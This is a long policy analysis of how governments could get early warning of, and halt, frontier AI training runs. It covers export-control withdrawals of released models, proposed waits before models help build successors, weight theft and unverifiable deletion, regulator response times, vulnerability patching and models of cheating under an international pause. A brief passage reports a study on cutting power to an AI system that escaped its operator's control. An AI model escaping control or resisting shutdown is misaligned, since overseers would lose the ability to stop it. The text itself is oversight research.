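On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions …* (2026), an article in Lawfare about the administration's handling of new models, calls the result a licensing system in practice. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) says that in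 late July it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether the government's framework was truly voluntary.

The episode shows that a government can act against a finished model without a reporting rule if it finds a law that applies. But export controls restrict who may receive a technology. They can end customers' access to a model while leaving the weights on the developer's computers, so Anthropic could offer its models again after 19 days without retraining them. If the government had been worried about theft of the weights or dangerous use inside the company, the withdrawal would have done little to help.

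Acting after release also disrupts customers' work. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, three days before the government intervened. A review completed before launch could have led to the same restrictions without taking away a service people had just begun to use. The limits on GPT-5.6 came closer to this outcome because OpenAI applied them from the start.

### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

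In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a rule for the period before release. He suggests five principles for US legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI models to improve the next generation of models. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a proposal under which a company that develops a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the period substantially longer. Amodei wants to avoid a future in which models build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. He accepts that AI companies have for years used models for routine tasks,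 such as speeding up the arithmetic on their chips and writing code to filter data.

Amodei would also require a risk assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model or deploys one internally. This is the only duty in these US laws and proposals that must be met at the start of every frontier run, though Amodei does not say in the passage whether the government would receive the assessment. He would let the government block dangerous training as well as releases. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), so California could require notice before training.

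A waiting period makes a completion report more useful. Suppose the company reports on the last day of training and then waits *w* days before using the model for research on its successor. The authority can act before that research begins if

*r* ≤ *w*.

If a company must wait 60 days before starting the research, a response that takes 30 days takes effect 30 days before the research begins, instead of 30 days after, as it would without a wait. To enforce the rule, the authority needs to know when training ended and when the research began, but so far companies can largely decide for themselves when training ended.

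As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. A response that took 30 days would come 16 days after the wait ended. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

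### How much would the wait slow development?

Critics doubt that the wait is long enough. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two".

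A simple calculation shows how this works. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one, then *w* days of work with the old model are worth *w*/*s* days with the new one. Each generation of models therefore loses

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

With a 60-day wait and research 1.5 times as fast, the company loses 20 days per generation, or 120 days over six generations. With a 14-day wait, it loses under 5 days per generation, or 28 days in all. These figures leave out training time and any compounding between generations, but they show why a 60-day wait can set a company back by far less than 60 days of progress.

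Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports results for earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are medians of wide distributions, and the 60- to 90-day results generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

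Lifland reports that, in the same model, postponing a pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days if the rest of the company's research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If this is right, an authority that only postponed the start of a run would gain little time, however early it received notice.

Lifland supports the wait but wants it longer. He would prefer to limit the computation available for AI research, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and an agreement with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes Anthropic's 14 days more harshly. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped during each wait, the total delay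 would be 84 days.

People also dispute whether AI companies should set the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow. This is a good reason to put the waiting period in law and have someone outside the company check the dates, as Amodei himself proposes.

These estimates measure how long the wait delays new abilities, but not what testers could learn from a finished model in 60 days, before the company uses it to build another. That knowledge may be the larger benefit for a regulator.

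The rule would need careful drafting to avoid two gaps. A company could release a series of small improvements, none "significantly" more capable than the last, and never have to wait. It could also use a late checkpoint for research while training continues, since Anthropic's promise covers only the 14 days after training. A law could close the first gap by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, and the second by applying the same limits to each model's checkpoints.

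### The case for reporting after training

One advantage of reporting after training is that the developer can give the exact amount of computation it used instead of a range. Completion reports also concern only models that exist, whereas a quarter of the notices of intent would be false alarms if a quarter of planned runs never took place.

Tests of a finished model also need a much smaller safety margin than the 21 points in the earlier checkpoint example, although users may still find ways to get better performance from the model. Companies give away less in a late report, because they may soon announce most of what it contains.

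For some dangers, a report before release is early enough. Criminals can't use a model to write malware or plan an attack until they have access to it. If the company keeps the weights secure and limits internal use, a review before release can deal with misuse by customers, and the authority can base its decision on evidence instead of forecasts.

### Once the weights exist

The main argument against relying on late reports is that a finished model is hard to take back. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models because containing them afterwards would be much harder. These include models that can't cause a catastrophe themselves but could substantially help to develop one that can.

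Use of a finished model is harder to prevent than training, partly because it takes less hardware. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A government has to watch a small number of very large clusters to prevent training, but it may have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy to prevent use of a finished model. Once training ends, the developer can also run many copies on the training cluster. If each copy needs ten chips, a 100,000-chip cluster can run 10,000 copies at once.

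The weights are also easy to move. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models take up about 1 terabyte. Someone with access could copy them in little more than two hours, even over an ordinary connection of 1 gigabit a second. An authority that needs 30 days to respond can't rely on stopping a theft after it begins.

Deleting the weights would not settle the matter, because verifiable deletion remains an unsolved problem. Training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and leaves numerous checkpoints in storage. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone could extract the weights through a side-channel attack, which recovers data from physical signals such as a chip's power use. Barnett points out that the developer could do this much more easily than an outsider. A state that had deleted every copy might therefore be unable to prove it to a rival.

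Barnett concludes that once such a model exists, governments should at least monitor what the developer runs on its chips and watch for attempts to remove the weights. Even this may fail if someone copied the weights before the monitoring began. A report at the end of training leaves no time to set up these controls before the model exists, and a report just before release may come months after that.

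This argument applies only to models that are dangerous enough. For most models, an extra copy would be a commercial loss but not a threat to the public, so a late completion report does little harm. But nobody can reliably tell in advance which models are dangerous enough, and Barnett acknowledges that no one knows how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous AI development by itself.

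A completion report could at least reduce the uncertainty about copies. The developer could list every place where it stores the weights, with the digital fingerprint of each checkpoint and the names of people with access. Inspectors could then check that the listed copies were secure, but they could not confirm that the list was complete.

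## How much warning regulators and rival states need

The 30-day response time used in the examples so far is optimistic for a regulator that has not prepared. Rival states may have longer to respond, because their deadline is the day another country overtakes them, which can be months after that country starts training.

### Five steps from notice to action

A regulator that receives a notice has to read it, ask about anything missing, arrange tests, decide what to do, and act. No regulator appears to have published how long these steps take, so the table combines figures from separate events and proposals. The White House's unpublished testing framework may set times for some of the steps.

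| Step | Nearest evidence | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Read the notice | None found, so this is a guess | 2 |
| Ask questions | Reply deadlines in the 2024 US proposal | 51 |
| Arrange tests | The four weeks in Erben and colleagues' example | 28 |
| Decide | The US government's clearance of GPT-5.6 | 12 |
| Act | Anthropic's withdrawal of two models | 1 |

Done one after another, the steps take 94 days, longer than a 90-day training run. If the regulator prepares its tests while it waits for answers, the total falls to 66 days. If developers must submit a complete form and the regulator keeps a testing team ready, only reading, deciding and acting remain, which take 15 days. Running the tests for 30 days, the most that the voluntary US order of June 2026 allows, would raise that to 45 days.

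A regulator deciding whether a run may start has no model to test. It would need about 66 days' notice if it had to ask a full round of questions, and about 15 if it didn't. A good form therefore saves a regulator more time than any other change in the table.

The 12-day figure for a decision comes from a single case. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that the limited release of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June and that the administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's abilities before 26 June, so the officials probably spent more than 12 days on the question.

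A developer can act on a government order within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the export-control directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June and began removing access the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported on 13 June that both models were off. Stopping a training run should be about as quick, but confirming from outside that it has stopped would take longer.

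The government sent that directive three days after Fable 5 went on general release, but a full response took longer. US officials had helped to test the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so they had already done some of the slow work. They also seem to have left most of their questions until after sending it. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government then worked with the company for two weeks. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and it relaxed the remaining controls a few days later.

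A regulator could treat a training run the same way, ordering a short halt and investigating afterwards. A mistaken halt would destroy nothing, because the developer keeps its checkpoint, but the chips might stand idle. At the $4.8 million a day assumed earlier for 100,000 chips, a 19-day halt, the length of the June withdrawal, would cost up to $91 million. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding, and a developer in the same position would want a quick way to appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to define the power and guarantee disclosure and access to the courts. Such a law would also save time, because officials would not have to search for a legal basis during an emergency.

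### What defenders did with nine weeks

People who maintain software also need warning if a new model is very good at breaking into computers, because they have to fix the flaws it can find before attackers can use the model. In 2026, some of them had about nine weeks to do this.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that selected organisations would get access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model of the same class open to the general public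 (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Counting from the announcement, defenders had a 63-day head start.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May update with the same main title, gives results from day 45. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model flagged another 6,202. Human reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

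Flaws had become easy to find, and the delay now came from the people who had to check, report and patch each one. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Organisations that could fix their own code moved faster. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Businesses used a weaker, publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

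Nine weeks is less time than the software industry normally allows before a single flaw is made public. Researchers customarily publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. An unpatched flaw found on 7 April would have stayed confidential until 6 July, 27 days after the launch of Fable 5.

Some defenders had far less time. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, extended access to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. They had a week at most before the general release, and had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

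The backlog was still there months later. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) examined the public records almost five months into the project. Of 26,153 findings, Anthropic's ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard gave 421, which is still only 1.6% of the total. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). In May, Anthropic could reasonably reply that most of the 90-day periods had just begun, but that explanation was much weaker by the time of Garrity's count.

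The total overstates the danger. Among findings that both the model and the maintainers rated, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity.

Fable 5 came with safeguards against use for hacking, so its general release didn't give attackers everything the defenders had. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for such a release. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If that forecast is right, the defenders' more important deadline falls between December 2026 and June 2027.

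A notice at the start of training would have helped the defenders mainly with staffing. Nobody could search for flaws with Mythos before it existed, but software organisations could have recruited reviewers and shortened their patching cycles, and a shortage of people delayed the patches. If the model trained for 90 days, the notice would have given them 90 more days to do this. Belfield lists cybersecurity and police responses among the preparations such a notice makes possible. However, the developer would have had to state in the notice that it expected the model to have strong hacking skills, and expected abilities are the least reliable part of an early notice.

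### How long a rival takes to catch up

If two rival states agree to pause the development of more capable AI and one secretly continues, the other has to find out and restart its own work before the cheater gets ahead.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates the time available by modeling a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The model can be used to test proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause frontier AI development from 2035 to 2040.

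If the follower cheats, the leader can respond in time only if

*D* + *I* < *T*<sub>c</sub>.

*D* is the detection delay, from the start of the cheating to its discovery. *I* is the implementation delay, from the discovery until the leader has restarted. *T*<sub>c</sub> is the catch-up time the follower needs to reach the level where the leader stopped. (Gan uses some different letters.) If the pause is due to end before the leader could respond, the leader restarts on schedule and the remaining pause replaces *D* + *I*. The condition resembles *r* ≤ *a* + *L*, except that time is counted from the start of the cheating, since a cheater sends no notice.

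At the start of the pause, the catch-up time is 12 months, twice the follower's lag. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress by picking up ideas from the leader and only 19% from its own research. As it gets closer, it has less left to copy, so the last part of the gap takes longest to close. If the follower's own research advances at a constant speed *v*, and copying closes a share *δ* of the gap *G* each month, then

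*T*<sub>c</sub> = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*v*).

If copying initially contributes four times as much as the follower's own research, this formula gives a catch-up time of about twice the original lag.

The same 12 months limit how long the leader can stop while the follower keeps going. If a home regulator halted all of the leader's frontier work for 30 days, the halt would use up about a twelfth of that time.

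During a mutual pause, both countries' AI capabilities stay fixed but their chips keep accumulating, so a secret programme that starts later makes the same progress faster. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that research capacity doubles every year because extra chips bring diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, catch-up time falls to 8.61 months if the programme starts one year into the pause, and to 5.74 months if it starts after two years.

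A fixed inspection standard therefore becomes less adequate as a pause goes on. A system that detects cheating within ten months is fast enough if the cheating begins on the first day of the pause. If it begins a year later, the same system detects it about six weeks after the follower has overtaken the leader.

### Why a 32% chance of detection can deter

An agreement also has to make cheating unattractive, which takes less monitoring than one might expect. Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 for a mutual pause, 3.2 for cheating that the rival doesn't answer in time, 1.0 for an open race, and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it ends its pause too, and the cheater gets the 1.0 of an open race.

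A country that cheats successfully gains 0.7 compared with pausing, but one that gets caught loses 1.5. With a probability *P* of timely detection, cheating doesn't pay if

*P* × 1.0 + (1 − *P*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which means that *P* must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

To turn this into a monitoring requirement, let *m* be the average number of discoveries a month while cheating goes on, and let *w* now stand for the response window, which is the catch-up time minus the implementation delay. The probability of at least one discovery within the window is 1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>. Setting it to at least 32% gives

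*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*,

where *ξ* = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383 measures how tempting it is to cheat. With a window of 12 months, inspectors need a detection rate of about 0.032 a month. At that rate they would take 31 months on average to discover the cheating, yet the one-in-three risk of discovery within the first year is enough to deter it.

This is weak protection if a government cheats anyway, because it would still succeed 68% of the time. Inspectors would need a detection rate six times as high to reduce that to 10%.

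A country will also not pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, and monitoring costs each of them 27 times the detection rate. The highest rate they will both pay for is therefore 1.5/27, or 0.056 a month. Even with the full 12-month window, that rate gives only a 49% chance of catching a cheater in time.

As the window shrinks, the rate needed for deterrence rises until it reaches this limit at *w* = 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months using unrounded figures. Gan calls this the critical window. The table assumes no implementation delay, so the response window equals the catch-up time.

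| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Detection rate needed (per month) | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

The window falls below the critical length at month 18.9. If implementation is delayed by one month, it does so at month 14.8, and if by two months, at month 10.9. Each month a government takes to respond therefore shortens the agreement by about four months.

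Restarting a national programme differs from regulating a company, but both require officials to check the evidence and decide. If a government took 94 days to respond, the total for the unprepared regulator above, interpolation between Gan's figures suggests that cooperation could hold only until about month 7. If it had agreed on its response in advance and could act in 15 days, cooperation would last for most of the 18.9 months.

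### How far to trust the dates

Gan presents these figures as an illustration, and no evidence supports the values given to survival and strategic control. The dates are sensitive to those values and to other assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could hold until month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, cooperation could never begin. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the limit would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

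The assumed lag of six months is close to the real one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. The share of the follower's progress that comes from copying is less certain, because Gan derives it from the assumed lag and catch-up time and doesn't measure it directly. If a follower six months behind kept pace entirely through its own research, it would catch up in six months, less than the critical window. If it also had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example.

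Being overtaken may also matter less than it does in Gan's model. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start passes the paused leader, but a leader that waits out the full 36-month pause still reaches the final milestone first because it has more computing power. The agreement's life is limited only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to do lasting damage to its rival.

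The values also understate the danger of racing in the scenario Gan uses for the rest of the paper, where a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. Restarting is initially so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower go ahead, so its threat to restart does not deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation can hold only from then until month 10.4.

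Finally, the model assumes that there are no false alarms and that every discovery is public. In practice, governments would probably spend weeks arguing about whether the evidence is good enough, which would lengthen the implementation delay.

The window shrinks in every one of Gan's variations that has a window, so this result is firmer than any of the dates. A treaty could allow for the shrinking by requiring faster detection each year or by scheduling an earlier restart. It could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research, which in the main example makes cooperation more valuable and extends it to month 25.5.

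### What a duty to notify would add

A notice removes the detection delay for a declared run. The other country learns of the run no later than the day it starts and can use the whole catch-up time to respond. Notices matter even during a pause, because countries would still train small models and do safety research, and a rival might otherwise mistake such a run for cheating.

A duty to declare training runs above a reporting threshold makes every undeclared one a violation. A state that wants to cheat will not declare its run, so notices won't reveal it. But if inspectors find the run by other means, they need to prove only that it took place and was missing from the list. Without the duty, they would have to show that the run was meant to produce a more capable model, which could take months of dispute. The simpler rule should therefore shorten the implementation delay.

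Declarations also narrow the search. If inspectors know of a million chips in a country, and declared training and other recorded work account for 900,000 of them, they can concentrate on the remaining 100,000. A cheater can respond by hiding chips or exaggerating how many its declared runs need, so inspectors still have to check a sample of the declared work. If declarations halved the cost of monitoring, cooperation in Gan's example would last until month 31.8, but nobody has measured how much they would save.

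### Notice before leaving an agreement

A state that no longer accepts an agreement's limits can withdraw openly, but treaties usually require it to wait for a set period after giving notice. Finke recommends a four-month period for an agreement that caps training computation.

The figure is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that gets enough chips for a run at the permitted limit and starts building a site for them. Members need to be able to withdraw from the agreement in time to stay ahead. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale is due to take 12 months.

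Under this argument, the notice period is short to benefit the state that leaves, but the remaining members would prefer a long one. If the leaving state gives notice, builds a data centre in four months and then trains for 90 days, the remaining members have about seven months before the run ends. If construction takes 12 months, they have about 15 months.

Construction times give less protection against the leading powers, which already have large data centres and would keep them during a pause to run existing models. They could switch the chips in them to training on the day their withdrawal took effect. However slow construction had become, the other members would again have seven months, made up of the four months' notice and the length of the run. In Gan's terms, if the follower left openly two years into the pause, the leader would have four months plus the 5.74 months of catch-up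 time, or nearly ten months, which is well above the critical window.

Four months is fairly short for a treaty notice period, at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements in Finke's dataset. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) require three months' notice of withdrawal, the Paris Agreement requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. Finke's appendix lists six months for the NPT, but Article X of the treaty specifies three. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993 but reversed the decision before the notice period ended, so even a short period can leave time for a state to change its mind. North Korea withdrew in 2003.

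Finke's calculation would need updating if builders got faster. It also assumes that members get no advance warning of an outsider's construction. If satellites or records of chip sales gave them several months' warning, they could accept a longer notice period without falling behind.

### Does warning make rivals race?

Notices might also make matters worse if a country or company that learns of a rival's run hurries to finish first. Economists have studied this with formal models of technology races. According to Gan, Emery-Xu and colleagues used a 2024 model to compare how much countries invest in safety under different information about one another's capabilities, and to study how uncertainty and the size of the winner's advantage affect the overall risk.

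Gan's payoffs can illustrate why information may help or harm. Suppose that monitoring discovers a secret advance in time in half of all cases, and that a country thinks its rival is racing with probability *q*. If the country advances, it expects 1.0 against a racing rival and 2.1 against a pausing one, the average of getting caught and getting away with it. If it pauses, it expects 2.5 against a pausing rival. Against a racing one it expects 0.8, because half the time it finds out and joins the race. Pausing is better when

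0.8*q* + 2.5(1 − *q*) > 1.0*q* + 2.1(1 − *q*),

that is, when *q* is below two-thirds.

A country that thinks its rival is 40% likely to be racing will pause if it gets no further information. With reliable notices, it would instead race in the 40% of cases where its rival races. The objection is correct in this case, because warning leads to more racing. A country that puts the probability at 80% will race without notices. With reliable ones, it would pause in the 20% of cases where its rival has no large run. Warning therefore does the most good between countries that already suspect each other of racing.

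This calculation treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but a country has less reason to start a run if it knows the run will be visible. A successful secret advance is worth 3.2, compared with 1.0 for the race that follows an open one. This is a reason for notice even between countries that trust each other. However, Gan finds that a mutual race remains a stable outcome even with enough monitoring to support a pause, because each country will race if it expects the other to.

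Companies without an agreement are mostly racing already, so a notice is more likely to change their schedules than their intentions. How much they can change depends on how early they hear. A competitor that learns of a 90-day run 60 days before it starts has 150 days to finish its own run first. Building a data centre in four months would leave only about 30 days for training, so new construction would hardly help. If the competitor already had a model design and enough chips, it could start its own 90-day run at once and finish 60 days ahead. If it heard only on the day training started, a run of the same length could at best tie.

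A competitor with a year's warning could build a data centre and train a model on it. Regulators can reduce this risk by keeping notices confidential and asking for firm dates only a few months ahead. Confidentiality is harder to arrange between states. If the United States and China saw each other's declared runs, as Scher and colleagues propose, each government could tell its own companies to hurry.

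## Lead time and the chance of halting a run

A prepared regulator might respond to a notice in 15 days and an unprepared one in 94, and a court case could add months. Since nobody knows in advance how long a response will take, it is more practical to estimate how likely an order is to arrive in time.

### The odds for each notice date

Suppose that the response time is equally likely to be anything from 30 to 150 days. This range is only an assumption, because no regulator has a record of halting training runs. The chance of a response within *t* days is then

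*P*(*r* ≤ *t*) = (*t* − 30) / 120

for any *t* between 30 and 150. It is zero for shorter periods and 100% for longer ones.

To calculate the chance of halting a run before it ends, set *t* to the time from notice to the end of the run, *a* + *L*. If the authority hears of a 90-day run on the day it starts, the chance is 60/120, or 50%. But a halt on day 89 achieves little if the model became dangerous earlier. If the model becomes dangerous two-thirds of the way through, on day 60, notice at the start gives a 30/120, or 25%, chance of halting the run before then.

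| Notice | Time left (days) | Halted before training starts | Halted by day 60 | Halted by day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days before the start | 150 | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| 30 days before the start | 120 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Day 0 | 90 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Day 45 | 45 | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Day 90 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Within the range, every 12 more days of notice raise the chance of halting the run by ten percentage points. Sixty days' notice is enough to be certain of stopping the run before it ends, 90 days' to be certain of stopping it by day 60, and 150 days' to be certain of preventing it from starting.

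Day 60 is also an assumption. Barnett warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after they have passed it. If the model is equally likely to become dangerous on any day of the run, the chance of acting in time is about 17% with notice at the start and 62.5% with notice 60 days ahead.

Preparation can help as much as early notice. If response times ranged evenly from 15 to 94 days (the two totals from the previous section), notice at the start would give a 95% chance of halting the run before it ended and a 57% chance of halting it by day 60. Shorter runs reduce the chance of a halt. With the original range of response times and a 30-day run, the chance is zero if notice comes at the start and 50% if it comes 60 days ahead.

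The calculation assumes that officials want to stop the run and can decide as quickly from an early notice as from a late one. But they may refuse to act on plans alone. If they wait for tests of a checkpoint from day 45, they have 15 days to finish everything else by day 60, however early the notice came. The early notice still helps because they can settle the legal questions and draft the order while they wait.

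### Stopping and restarting

To halt a run, engineers save a checkpoint and end the job on the chips, which requires little new technology. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the tools that governments might use. They found no technological hurdles to inspecting data centres or to restricting chips from within the data centre. They gave controls built into the chips their lowest grade, which is for tools that lack even working prototypes. For now, a halt therefore depends on the developer's staff or inspectors at the site.

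If the staff refuse, cutting the electricity may not work. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied how US authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could cut its power quickly and lawfully. In two recent events, on-site backup power had kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. If companies won't cooperate, Colgan and colleagues expect that officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

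The study covered AI systems already in use, which can run at many small sites. A large training run is easier to find, but a data centre built for training can also have backup power, and its owner can also go to court.

A saved checkpoint lets a developer resume a paused run, but it also makes a halt order easier to evade because training can resume elsewhere. Suppose an authority halts a 90-day run on day 60, with a third of the work left. The developer could finish in 30 days on the original 100,000 chips, or in 60 days on 50,000 similar chips at another site. An order that covers only the original data centre would not prevent this, so it should also forbid further training of the same weights anywhere.

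### What a day's pause costs

At the rental price assumed earlier, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day. The purchase price gives a lower estimate. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which are about as fast as those in the example, at roughly $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would cost $3.1 billion. Spread over four years, about as long as chips have stayed in use for frontier training, this comes to $2.1 million a day. The rental price is higher partly because it also covers electricity, buildings and the owner's profit. On these figures, a 30-day halt would cost between $64 million and $144 million.

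If the order stops only the training run, the developer can recover some of this by running existing models for customers on the chips. Contracts for power and rented chips continue either way. The paused model also becomes outdated. If algorithms get three times more efficient each year, then after a 90-day pause a competitor could reproduce the checkpoint with about 24% less computation than the developer used.

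By day 60, at the rental price, the developer has spent $288 million on computation, which a permanent ban would waste. The later an order comes, the more reason the developer has to fight it in court.

### Article IV of the draft treaty

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI in November 2025 deals with training in Article IV. Besides the ban on new runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, it bans post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for models that existed before the agreement. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP go through a fixed procedure:

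1. Before the run begins, the state reports it to the treaty body, with an estimate of the total computation. It gives the body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data.
2. Inspectors from the United States and China, present at the site, check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both must approve the run in writing, and either may refuse or demand changes.
3. The treaty body approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during training. The developer reports each change when it makes it.
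4. During the run, the treaty body may monitor the work and ask for checkpoints, including the final model.
5. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour, the treaty body can order a pause to that run, or to a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe.

If a state discovers an undeclared run above the thresholds, it must halt and report it, and training may resume only with the treaty body's approval. The treaty body may exempt activities it considers safe, such as training for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

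The first report contains far more than the EU's notice, because the treaty body would see the code. Any decision made before training should therefore be better informed.

### Why approval ends the race against time

A run that needs approval can't start until the authority has answered, so the lead time is always at least as long as the response time (*r* ≤ *a*), however slow the officials are. In the earlier example, requiring approval instead of 60 days' notice raises the chance of preventing an unwanted run from 25% to 100%, as long as the developer obeys the rule.

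The treaty needs this because many of the runs it permits would be very short. The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about seven hours and 10<sup>22</sup> in about four minutes. Even 1,000 of the same chips would reach 10<sup>24</sup> in 29 days, so a response 30 days or more after a start notice would come too late to halt any of these runs.

Requiring approval also gives developers a reason to file early, because filing late delays the run. Under a notification rule, a developer that fears an order to halt gains by reporting as late as the law allows. If approval takes between 30 and 150 days, with every length equally likely, a developer that applies on the day it is ready to train waits 90 days on average. If it applies 60 days earlier, the average wait falls to 34 days, and if it applies 150 days earlier, it doesn't wait at all.

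The drawback is that a slow or hostile authority can block harmless work without giving a decision. In the draft treaty, either the United States or China could block the other's runs this way. A fixed waiting period is a compromise. If training may begin 60 days after the report unless the authority objects, the odds are those in the first row of the table, and a developer with a harmless project knows the longest it will have to wait.

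Requiring approval doesn't help against a run that nobody declares, and once an approved run is under way, the treaty body again has to act before it finishes. Article III of the draft gives each member of the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, a veto over the treaty body's decisions, which would seem to include orders to pause. Either country could then prevent a run from starting, but could also keep one going by vetoing an order to pause it.

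Treaty proposals differ on which of these powers to include. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international agreements. Four include approval before training, and four include kill-switches, which disable chips. Three include both, one of which is the draft by Scher and colleagues.

### Who can order a stop today?

An authority without the legal power to stop a training run can't halt it, however early it is notified. The European Union, the United States and China all seem to lack a published law that expressly lets an official order a developer to stop training.

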